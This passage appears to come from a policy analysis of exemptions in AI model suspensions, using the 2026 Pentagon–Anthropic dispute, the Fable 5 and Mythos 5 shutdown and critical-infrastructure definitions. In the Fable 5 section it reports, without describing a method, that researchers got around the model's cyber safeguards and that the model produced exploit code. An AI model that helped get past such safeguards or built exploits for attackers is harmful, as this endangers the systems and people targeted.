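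The Pentagon said it acted because the military must be free to use technology for all lawful purposes, and a vendor that restricts a critical capability inserts itself into the chain of command. Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (Fortune, 2026). Neither side argued that Claude was too capable to leave running. The government was suspending one supplier and could buy similar models from others.

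Civilian users had less time. The General Services Administration terminated the government-wide purchasing agreement under which the Department of Health and Human Services, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and several national laboratories had tested or adopted Claude. The health department therefore lost its purchasing route while the armed forces kept the model. This difference may reflect how each was using Claude more than how the government ranked them, since a pilot project is easier to drop than a tool in use in a war. A source told Reuters that the military was using Anthropic's technology for operations in Iran as the designation took effect (*Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, March 6, 2026).

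A formal exemption followed within days. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) describes an internal memo signed on March 6 by Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. The memo allowed use of Claude to continue past the six months "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risks and get it approved. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected a flurry of requests, partly because contractors would struggle to certify that their software contained no Anthropic code.

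This exemption is narrower than most clauses governments have written for themselves. It requires an application and applies only when there is no alternative, which somebody can check. But the department that wanted to use the model also judged the applications.

Davies also told officials to remove Anthropic's products first from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. The Pentagon distrusted the supplier and least wanted its software where a failure would be worst, so it gave these systems priority for removal, although governments usually cite their importance as a reason to exempt them. A government that joined a suspension because it distrusted AI itself might likewise want AI removed from nuclear command first, and its rival would have little reason to object.

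Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban on March 26. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes that the Pentagon remained free to use other contractors. In the Washington case, a federal appeals court declined on April 8 to put the other designation on hold, partly because doing so would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted vendor during the conflict with Iran. Civilian agencies were unsure what they could use. On June 10, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were pressing for new AI tools while the White House stayed silent.

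The National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications, reportedly got separate treatment. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which relays a New York Times report, states that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles personally approved continued supply because intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Anthropic's Mythos also ran on older chips, which supposedly made it the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks.

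The contract, which was still being finalized, reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and omitted the "any lawful use" language that had derailed the earlier talks. The White House was therefore prepared to accept the kind of restriction that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for demanding. It also approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to congressional approval. The chips would eventually end the shortage that justified the exemption, but those who benefit from such an exemption have little incentive to speed up delivery.

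Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that by June the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations as well as network defense, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

The Pentagon's own use of Claude ended in the autumn. On September 10, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). All the work on Maven, a Palantir system that analyzes intelligence and helps select targets, had moved months earlier. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

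The courts have not settled the legal question. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government's California designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order also covered the instruction to federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, but *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On September 25, the Washington appeals court upheld the other designation two to one, holding that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security work. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, covers the decision).

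The Pentagon's ban eventually removed almost all Claude deployments, but it may not have reduced the military's AI compute or capability at all. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Trump's order, and Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was defending his department's decision, so his praise is weak evidence of the replacements' quality, but the military clearly did not go without frontier models.

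The move still took about seven months, even though other companies had comparable models ready to sell. A mutual suspension of frontier models would leave no comparable model to buy, so armed forces that needed more than six months to change suppliers could argue for a much longer wind-down or a permanent exemption.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second suspension affected Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives vetted organizations its strongest cybersecurity models. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and eWeek reported in June that there were 150. The first model they received was Mythos Preview.

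On June 9 Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests or answers that could help a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a trick that got past them would usually reach only harmless material. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and states that Fable 5 offers attackers no such advantage. The two should be about equally capable at work unrelated to hacking.

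Three days later, on June 12 at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and eWeek reports that the NSA examined the findings and concluded that users could remove the safeguards. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

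CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* shows that the directive did not order a general shutdown. However, the White House had reportedly phoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. and demanded that it disable the models within about 90 minutes. Officials may have wanted a general shutdown even though the written order was narrower.

Anthropic's older models kept running. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order would not affect any of the company's other models. The statement does not mention Mythos Preview by name, but on those terms partners who still had access to it could keep using it after losing its successor.

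Anthropic also disputed that the bypass was dangerous. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, although researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic was right, the shutdown took two models offline but left the ability that had alarmed the government available in other companies' models.

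Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, according to a letter quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Anthropic described these partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, put their number at more than 100 companies and institutions and noted that it was unclear which ones the government would select. The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed off while talks continued.

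The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing capacity for joint testing.

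The three measures give very different results for the last week of June. By number of users, the suspension remained almost complete, because Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was still off, and only about a hundred organizations had Mythos 5. By highest capability, the suspension had ended on June 26, because the strongest model from before the order was running again. By number of systems, half were back if we count Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two products, or all if we count the one underlying model they share.

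### Who regained access first

Users who could cite national security or critical infrastructure generally kept access longer or regained it sooner, and some got a model unavailable to the public. The Pentagon continued using Claude for months after most civilian agencies had to stop. The White House reportedly approved Mythos for the NSA while the rest of the Defense Department was replacing Claude. In June, infrastructure operators regained access to the version with fewer safeguards, five days before everyone else regained access to the one with more safeguards.

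Security agencies did not always get priority, however. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on June 24 that some of the agency's staff could no longer use the model. Less than three weeks earlier, the NSA had been reported to be using Mythos for offensive operations. The change suggests that access depended on the decisions of a few officials at least as much as on a fixed ranking of users.

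Nationality also explains the June sequence more simply than a preference for critical uses does. The order concerned foreign nationals, so American organizations were the natural ones to readmit, and a vetted company can check its employees' nationality far more easily than a public website can check its visitors'. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, so an overseas company that defended a power grid could have waited longer than an American one that did the same work. The sequence is better evidence that Washington gave priority to American users than to critical uses.

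The two suspensions had different motives. The export order arose from fears that hackers would bypass safeguards, and Deccan Chronicle's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* treats it as separate from the Pentagon's complaint about restrictions on military use. Officials still made exemptions for similar users in both cases. But both cases involve the same government, the same company and the same few months, so they are weak evidence of how other governments would behave.

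The two suspensions also weren't mutual. One government imposed both, and no rival halted anything in return, whereas the pause that Anthropic's own researchers had offered on June 4 was conditional on others stopping too. This probably made exemptions easier to grant. Lutnick could clear a hundred organizations without publishing their names or his criteria, because no other country's restraint depended on his decision. In a mutual suspension, a rival would want to see the list and might demand one of equal length. A government might then grant fewer exemptions or negotiate a generous set in advance.

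### The defenders' case for early access

Cybersecurity teams want to be the first to get the strongest AI models because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Defenders can fix a flaw if they find it first; otherwise, attackers can exploit it until somebody notices. Getting a model that is good at finding flaws sooner is therefore an advantage to either side. Defenders with a weaker model will miss some of the flaws that an attacker with a stronger one would find.

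There is some evidence that the need is real. A US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorized test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Skilled people presumably already protected those systems, so a water company with a small security team would probably have more flaws.

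The harm from a short interruption is less clear, because patching was already Glasswing's bottleneck. If maintainers of the affected software could fix 500 serious flaws a week, a backlog of 10,000 would take them 20 weeks. A two-week pause in the search would then delay no fixes unless the newer model would have found something more urgent than the flaws already in the backlog. Models can also help write fixes, though, and switching off a model used that way would slow patching too. In its account of the June shutdown, Anthropic apologizes for the disruption to users but mentions no attack that Mythos 5 would have prevented. Two weeks may have been too short for the harm to become visible, particularly if partners still had Mythos Preview.

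Over a longer suspension, the argument depends on what attackers have. If the best available attack tools keep improving, a defender restricted to last year's model falls further behind each month. A mutual suspension should slow that improvement, at least among the parties that comply. Criminals and governments outside the pledge would still have whatever models they had already obtained, and might build better ones. Defenders would need a model at least as good as those, but not necessarily the strongest in existence. Limiting the exemption to Mythos Preview, for example, would cap the capability it allows and might be enough as long as attackers had nothing better.

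A more serious difficulty is that models exempted for defense can also be used for attack. A model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid can find them in a rival's, and the reported NSA operations suggest that governments will use that ability. If two rivals each exempt their strongest cyber model for defense, each keeps its best means of attacking the other. Each side's defenders can then cite the other's model as the reason they need their own, even if neither government trains anything new.

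## How ordinary AI use comes to count as defense or critical use

An exemption can widen without anyone changing its wording, as the US government found when it tried to list critical infrastructure. In 2001 Congress defined the term as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Department of Homeland Security later asked states and territories to nominate assets for a national database. The database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

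Congress had not amended the definition in those years, but states and cities had applied it inconsistently. New York listed its subway stations one by one, while San Francisco listed its entire light-rail system as a single asset. Congress tightened the procedure in 2007, and officials later judged nominations against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and harm to national security. A separate list of the most important assets had 1,404 entries in May 2021, 88 of them in the top category. The definition stayed the same throughout, so the number of entries depended on how officials applied it.

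A petting zoo gained very little from being in the database. In a mutual suspension, organizations would try much harder to qualify for such a list, because being on it could determine whether they kept their AI.

### Shared models

Older AI systems mostly did one job each, such as recognizing objects in images, so an exemption for one system covered only that job. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these systems with the general-purpose models behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

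Suppose a developer serves one frontier model to 1,000 organizations, and a suspension exempts 30 of them, all hospitals. The developer can cut off the other 970 and switch off most of its servers, but it must keep the whole model available to the hospitals, with engineers to run it and staff to watch for misuse. Reconnecting a customer would then take little more than a change to an access list. Each further exemption would therefore seem minor, and officials would find it hard to justify refusing a 31st organization.

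The exempt model also needs maintenance. If someone finds a way around its safeguards, the developer has to respond, as Anthropic did in June when it trained a new classifier for Fable 5. Few governments would insist that hospitals keep using a model with a known vulnerability, so exempting a model's use tends to mean allowing some training too.

Critical services also rely on AI indirectly. Hospitals, for example, depend on record systems maintained by programmers, many of whom use AI. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. If the record system is critical, there is a reasonable case for exempting the coding agent that repairs it, and also the AI that keeps the coding agent running. The case gets weaker at each step, because human programmers could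 do more of the work themselves, but there is no obvious point at which to stop granting exemptions.

### Contractors with two kinds of customer

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Fudan University lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. An exemption for "the armed forces and their contractors" would cover most of the best-known American AI developers, and it would extend to their civilian business unless the clause excluded it.

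Classified work is easier to separate from civilian work because it already runs on its own networks with vetted staff. Unclassified defense work is much more mixed. An aerospace company might have 1,000 engineers, 150 of whom work on military aircraft. All 1,000 use the same coding agent, and the company's fighter and airliner share some software. An exemption for the company would cover everyone, and limiting it to the 150 on military work would require the company to keep the accounts and code apart. When an engineer repairs shared software for the fighter, the company can honestly record the job as defense, even though the airliner gets the repair too.

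Technology also moves from exempt uses to ordinary ones. ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, written while the EU was drafting its AI law, argued that nobody can define in advance a technology that serves only national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware that NSO Group nominally sold for national security but that customers allegedly also used for law enforcement.

### Military-civil fusion in China

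Mishra and colleagues describe how China's policy of military-civil fusion integrates its civilian AI industry with the armed forces, and how Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. They also cite researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. This example is weak evidence that the military relies on commercial AI, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the researchers did not need the company's help.

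Military-civil fusion makes a defense exemption very hard to limit, because a state that can call on any company's model for security work can describe almost any of those models as a defense resource. American negotiators would probably cite this to justify treating China's whole AI industry as military. Chinese negotiators could point to the Pentagon's eight AI suppliers, or to Detachment 201, a US Army unit that took in senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and fight the consequences in court, while a Chinese company would have much less room to refuse. But in both countries, the same companies and models serve soldiers and civilians.

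There is no agreed text that would settle the argument. Mishra and colleagues found no global agreement regulating military AI in late 2025. A summit in Spain in early 2026 produced a nonbinding document that only 35 countries endorsed, compared with about 60 at each of the previous two summits. Horowitz and Kahn note in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

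### What three governments call critical

Negotiators who wanted to exempt critical uses would probably start from definitions their governments already have. The European Union's NIS2 directive (2022) sets cybersecurity duties for listed types of organization, usually medium-sized or larger. China's rules on "critical information infrastructure" have applied since September 2021, and DigiChina translated them into English in *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021). The American sectors below come from *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, the official list of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

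| Definition | Test | Sectors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; defense industry; emergency services; energy; finance; food and agriculture; government services; healthcare; information technology; nuclear; transport; water |
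| EU (NIS2) | The organization is of a listed type | Energy; transport; banking; financial markets; health; drinking water; waste water; digital infrastructure; managed IT services; public administration; space; post; waste; chemicals; food; manufacturing; digital providers; research |
| China | Loss or a data leak may "gravely harm" national security, the economy and people's livelihood, or the public interest | Telecommunications and information services; energy; transport; water; finance; public services; e-government; defense science and industry; "etc." |

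The American definition is stricter than the list of sectors suggests. A stadium belongs to the commercial facilities sector, but losing one stadium would not debilitate the country. A government could therefore keep an exemption narrow by applying the statutory test to each system, or make it broad by counting any system in a listed sector. A 1998 definition was narrower still and covered only systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". Auburn University (2025) argues that the United States has since broadened the term so much that it no longer helps officials set priorities.

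NIS2 mostly lists organizations rather than the specific activities that matter within them. It excludes companies that distribute drinking water only as a minor part of their business, but it covers all of a company that is mainly a water supplier, including its marketing department.

China's rules come closer to classifying systems by function. Each sector's regulator writes its own identification rules and must consider how important a system is to the sector's "critical and core activities", which could keep trivial systems out. However, the list of sectors ends in "etc.", and regulators must report their results to the operators and the public security ministry but don't have to publish them.

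If a suspension borrowed these definitions, common AI uses would plausibly fare as follows.

| AI use | United States | EU | China | If the AI stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a power grid | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Possible blackouts if engineers could not take over |
| Reading hospital scans | Exempt by sector | Exempt | Probably exempt, under "public services" or "etc." | Late or missed diagnoses |
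| Hospital billing assistant | Exempt by sector, but fails the statutory test | Exempt | Probably not a core activity | Slower payment |
| Bank's fraud detection | Exempt by sector; a large bank might pass the test | Exempt | Probably exempt | Higher losses and blocked payments |
| Cloud provider's coding agents | Arguable, under information technology | Exempt | Arguable, under information services | Slower software work |
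| Ranking posts on a social network | Arguable | Exempt | Arguable | Little harm |

Of the organizations the NIS2 directive covers, cloud providers matter most to a rival, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models. An exemption for everything a covered organization does would let these companies keep the coding agents that help build the next model. The directive also lists research organizations, so negotiators who copied its annexes to protect hospitals and waterworks would exempt much of the research that the suspension was supposed to halt.

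American law is less settled on this point. In June 2026 US data centers still had no critical infrastructure designation of their own, a gap that American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) criticizes. ARI wants the president to designate the entire AI sector, from chip factories and data centers to model training, so that it is better protected against attack. ARI's report does not concern suspensions. But if a president accepted the proposal after signing a pledge that exempted "critical infrastructure", the pledge would exempt the industry it was meant to stop, without any change to its text.

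*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects at least frontier models to be designated critical infrastructure one day, either through a new sector or through an existing one such as information technology. Hayden also points out that the space and cloud industries have asked for the same treatment.

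Governments do sometimes shorten their lists. The United States once had 18 critical infrastructure sectors, as the Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* shows, but the two that were removed, postal services and national monuments, became parts of other sectors. A better example is from August 2026, the month of ARI's proposal, when the White House cut its list of critical and emerging technologies from 18 categories to 14 and dropped data centers and advanced cloud services, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД — это обыденность* (2026). Broad definitions therefore don't always expand, but the party that applies them can choose when to expand them.

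### Why users would seek exempt status

The definitions in Europe and China mainly impose duties. A Chinese operator that neglects these duties and refuses to correct the failure faces a fine of up to a million yuan. Companies subject to such duties have reason to argue that they are not critical. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed removing the smallest providers of domain-name services from NIS2 as part of a plan to reduce compliance burdens, according to the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026). The same proposal would add other digital services to NIS2, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package*.

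Under a suspension, companies designated as critical would keep AI while their competitors lost it, so companies that now play down their importance would start to stress it. Industries in the United States already ask for critical designation, which brings them free cybersecurity services and threat intelligence.

A list of critical infrastructure sectors has been used before to help decide who may keep working. In March 2020, when American states were closing businesses because of the coronavirus, CISA used its list to advise them on which workers should stay at work. Officials had drawn up the list to protect assets from attack, but it was convenient in an emergency because it already existed. Negotiators of an AI suspension might well reuse such a list if they were short of time.

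The lobbying for access to Anthropic's restricted models suggests how much demand there could be for exemptions. Organizations lobbied the company for two months for access to Mythos Preview, and in early June Anthropic expanded access from about 40 organizations to around 200, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Many of them probably had good security reasons, but security companies also advertised their access, which suggests it had commercial value. Other frontier models were freely on sale at the time, and the lobbying would presumably be more intense if they were not.

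Exempt use can grow even if officials exempt no new companies. Suppose 100 companies each do one unit of AI work and a suspension exempts ten of them. If the other 90 pay the exempt companies to do half of their former AI work, exempt use rises from 10 units to 55. A rule that exempts companies by name allows this unless it also limits them to their own critical work.

### How far exempt users depend on frontier models

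Armed forces have the best-documented claim to critical use. ARI reports that the US military already relies on AI for logistics and predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and has used it for real-time targeting in Iran. In 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven, the targeting and intelligence system, a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the military's plans and budget. In June a presidential memorandum gave national security agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could rapidly adopt "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors".

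Using several vendors protects the military if one fails or refuses to cooperate, but not if a suspension halts them all. In March, the Pentagon's test for exempting Claude was that there be "no viable alternative". Far more uses would meet that test during such a suspension.

Intelligence agencies disclose less. According to ARI, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis revealed that the agency had recently used AI to produce its first autonomous intelligence report. This is a sign that the CIA is adopting AI, but analysts could presumably still write such a report themselves.

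The broader figures also measure use better than dependence. In a 2024 survey by the consulting firm Ernst & Young, 64% of federal employees used AI applications at least several times a week. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023, with a forecast of $38.8 billion for 2028. Both the survey and the spending figures cover AI of every kind. The Pentagon's seven-month move away from Claude is better evidence of dependence.

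Reliance on frontier models is harder to establish for utilities and hospitals. ARI lists what energy companies do with AI, such as predicting which equipment will fail and spotting unusual events on the grid, but doesn't say what share of utilities use frontier models for this work. Across business generally, a 2025 study cited by ARI found that 60% of organizations had evaluated generative AI tools built for companies, but only 5% had put them into production. Adoption has surely risen since then, but adoption rates don't show how many organizations could no longer manage without the tools.

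### Older and narrower models

Some of the most important infrastructure uses are older than frontier models. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, according to a 2024 US Treasury report that ARI cites. Researchers and power companies have long used machine learning, the broader family of methods that includes frontier models, to analyze data from sensors, meters and power plants. A suspension limited to frontier models would not affect those older systems, and companies could move back to them some of the work that newer systems now do. Department of Energy researchers warned that, without precautions, general-purpose models can give unpredictable outputs in energy applications, so a narrower model may be the safer choice for balancing a grid.

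Utilities now also use generative AI for tasks such as planning new lines and preparing permit applications. These tasks matter to a utility, but a late permit does not cut off anyone's power. The people who did them before AI could do them again, though more slowly.

Hospitals also use AI for both critical and routine work. Losing the model that reads scans can endanger patients, while losing a billing assistant delays payment. Software that drafts doctors' notes falls in between, because doctors who have to write their own notes see fewer patients. Reading scans does not necessarily require a frontier model, since developers built narrow systems for medical images long before chatbots. Someone has to check, for each hospital, whether it still has a narrow system and whether that system is as accurate as the frontier model.

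Even billing can become urgent. In February 2024 a cyberattack disabled Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. For weeks, many hospitals struggled to get paid and some patients had trouble filling prescriptions. But that attack took down the payment network itself, and a hospital that lost only its AI assistant could still submit bills by hand. The case therefore supports exempting the network's essential software more than it supports exempting every assistant connected to it.

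Newer AI models are hardest to replace in cyber defense. Security teams have used AI to scan logs for anomalies since the 1990s, but older models could not find flaws as fast as Mythos Preview. According to ARI, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, while models a year earlier were finding single or double digits. The same ability helps attackers. When Anthropic gave the model 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, it crashed the system with 18 of them and built eight distinct exploits, each in under six hours. Axios reported that such work used to take weeks. Utilities therefore have much less time to install a patch before someone can attack them.

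Flynn (2026), testifying to the US Senate for a technology trade association, said its members were giving advanced models to infrastructure operators, software developers and security companies. The association has an interest in selling those models, but the three groups do need them, some more than others. A water company mostly needs a patch and someone to install it, while the company that wrote the software needs a model to find the flaw. Exempting a few hundred software makers and security teams might therefore protect thousands of utilities that had no frontier model of their own.

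### When the widening is honest

Defenders of broad exemptions can reply that very little of this is cheating. The Pentagon uses AI in its operations, and hospitals reassign staff when software takes over their work. Widening an exemption can also correct a mistake, for instance if the drafters forgot ambulance dispatch. The evidence from 2026 largely supports this reply, since most of the organizations that asked for access to restricted models had a plausible use for them.

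Whatever the reason for an exemption, the AI use it covers keeps running. Suppose a country's frontier AI uses 100 units of compute. Defense uses 10, functions that keep people alive use 5, and the other work of hospitals, utilities and emergency services uses 15. Banks, cloud providers, manufacturers and other organizations in listed sectors use 45, and everyone else uses 25. An exemption for defense and life-preserving functions leaves 15 units running. If officials exempt hospitals, utilities and emergency services as whole organizations, 30 units keep running. If they exempt every listed sector, 75 units keep running, and the suspension covers 25% of compute instead of 85%.

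Every official in this example could be telling the truth, and a rival that believed them all would still face five times as much running AI as it had expected. Much of that AI could help build better models. If the rival applied the same definitions at home, each country would have halted only a quarter of its frontier compute.

Genuine need for AI also grows while an exemption lasts. A hotel chain that loses its AI has to retrain its staff, and after two years it may not need the AI back. An exempt hospital is under no such pressure and can keep replacing retiring radiologists with software. If it had ten radiologists when the suspension began, it might have six at the end. Its case for an exemption would then be stronger than at the start, partly because it had been exempt.

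## Why a rival cannot tell an exempt use from a broken pledge

The wider an exemption, the less a rival can learn by watching a country's chip purchases, new buildings, electricity use and hiring. If the country has promised to switch off every frontier model, a large AI data center running at full power looks suspicious. But if its hospitals, banks and armed forces may keep their models, it will have busy data centers even when it keeps its promise.

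Outsiders can already see much of the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI located the facilities that house about 15% of the chips, though it searched only for large facilities. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. None of this reveals what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that, whatever rule a treaty sets, much of the difficulty lies in identifying which models, data and code a party used.

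### Suspicion with and without an exemption

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising an estimate when new evidence arrives. It compares how often the evidence would appear if a suspicion were true with how often it would appear if the suspicion were false.

Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance (its prior) that the other state is cheating. The rival then sees that the state's largest data center is busy. A cheating state's data center would look busy 90% of the time. With no exemption, an honest state's would look busy only 10% of the time, perhaps because its ordinary computing resembled AI work from outside.

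In a hypothetical group of 100 such states, 20 cheat, and 18 of the cheaters have a busy data center. Eight of the 80 honest states also have one. The rival would see 26 states with busy data centers, 18 of them cheating. For each of those 26 states, its estimate of the probability of cheating should rise from 20% to 18/26, or about 69%.

Now suppose the suspension has an exemption so broad that an honest state's data center looks busy 80% of the time. The same 18 cheating states have busy data centers, but so do 64 honest ones. Suspicion rises only to 18/82, or about 22%. As a formula, where *h* is the chance that an honest state's data center looks busy:

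Chance of cheating, given a busy data center = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *h*)

| Exemption | Honest state looks busy | Suspicion if busy | Suspicion if quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Narrow | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Broad | 80% | 22% | 11% |

The last column shows another cost of a broad exemption. A quiet data center is less reassuring, because honest states now rarely have one.

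More evidence of the same quality helps the rival very little. Without an exemption, a busy data center is nine times as likely in a cheating state as in an honest one, but with the broad exemption it is only 1.125 times as likely. The rival would need about 19 independent signs of that strength to become as suspicious as one sign would make it without the exemption, and the signs probably would not be independent. For example, the expansion of a state's exempt cyber command would explain its chip purchases, its electricity use and its new engineers.

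Weak evidence also barely changes what people already believe. With the broad exemption, an official who starts at 5% ends at 6%, and a colleague who starts at 60% ends at 63%. Without an exemption, they would end at 32% and 93%. They would still disagree, but both would take the matter seriously.

The numbers are invented, and the example keeps the prior at 20%, though an exemption might raise it by making cheating safer. Signs of training remain strong evidence of cheating if the exemption covers only the use of existing models, but not if it also covers training models for defense.

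### Distinguishability and integration

Governments have faced this problem with many older technologies that have both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point to two properties, distinguishability and integration, to explain why states agreed to limit some of these technologies and not others.

Distinguishability here means how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how much the two versions differ in appearance, development and patterns of use, and on how quickly someone can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to catch a violation.

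Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more secrets unrelated to the agreement a country risks revealing when it allows inspections. For example, a foreign inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships can also learn about the other ships there.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
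| Few uses | Best prospects for agreement (long-range rockets since 1970) | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) |
| Many uses | Agreement possible with intelligence or limited inspections (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970) |

Soviet missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting their missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit long-range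 missiles. Other scholars credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that US intelligence analysts could distinguish the two kinds of rocket in a 1971 estimate because the rockets themselves had changed.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred nuclear weapons from orbit without provisions for verification, because American officials believed they could recognize an orbiting weapon. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile and harder to tell from weapons, since one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might help in principle but could expose too much about American military and civilian systems.

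Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, counting some more than once because they changed significantly, for a total of 29 cases. They judge that 23 cases strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral. Such a favorable result calls for some caution, since they classified the cases themselves. Motor vehicles, for example, count as strong support because no agreement limits them, but governments may never have wanted one. The rocket and satellite histories are more persuasive because they involve the same two rivals, whose ability to reach agreement changed as the technology did.

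### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Signs of a system's purpose would be hidden in its code, which states would be reluctant to show because so many other military and commercial systems depend on AI.

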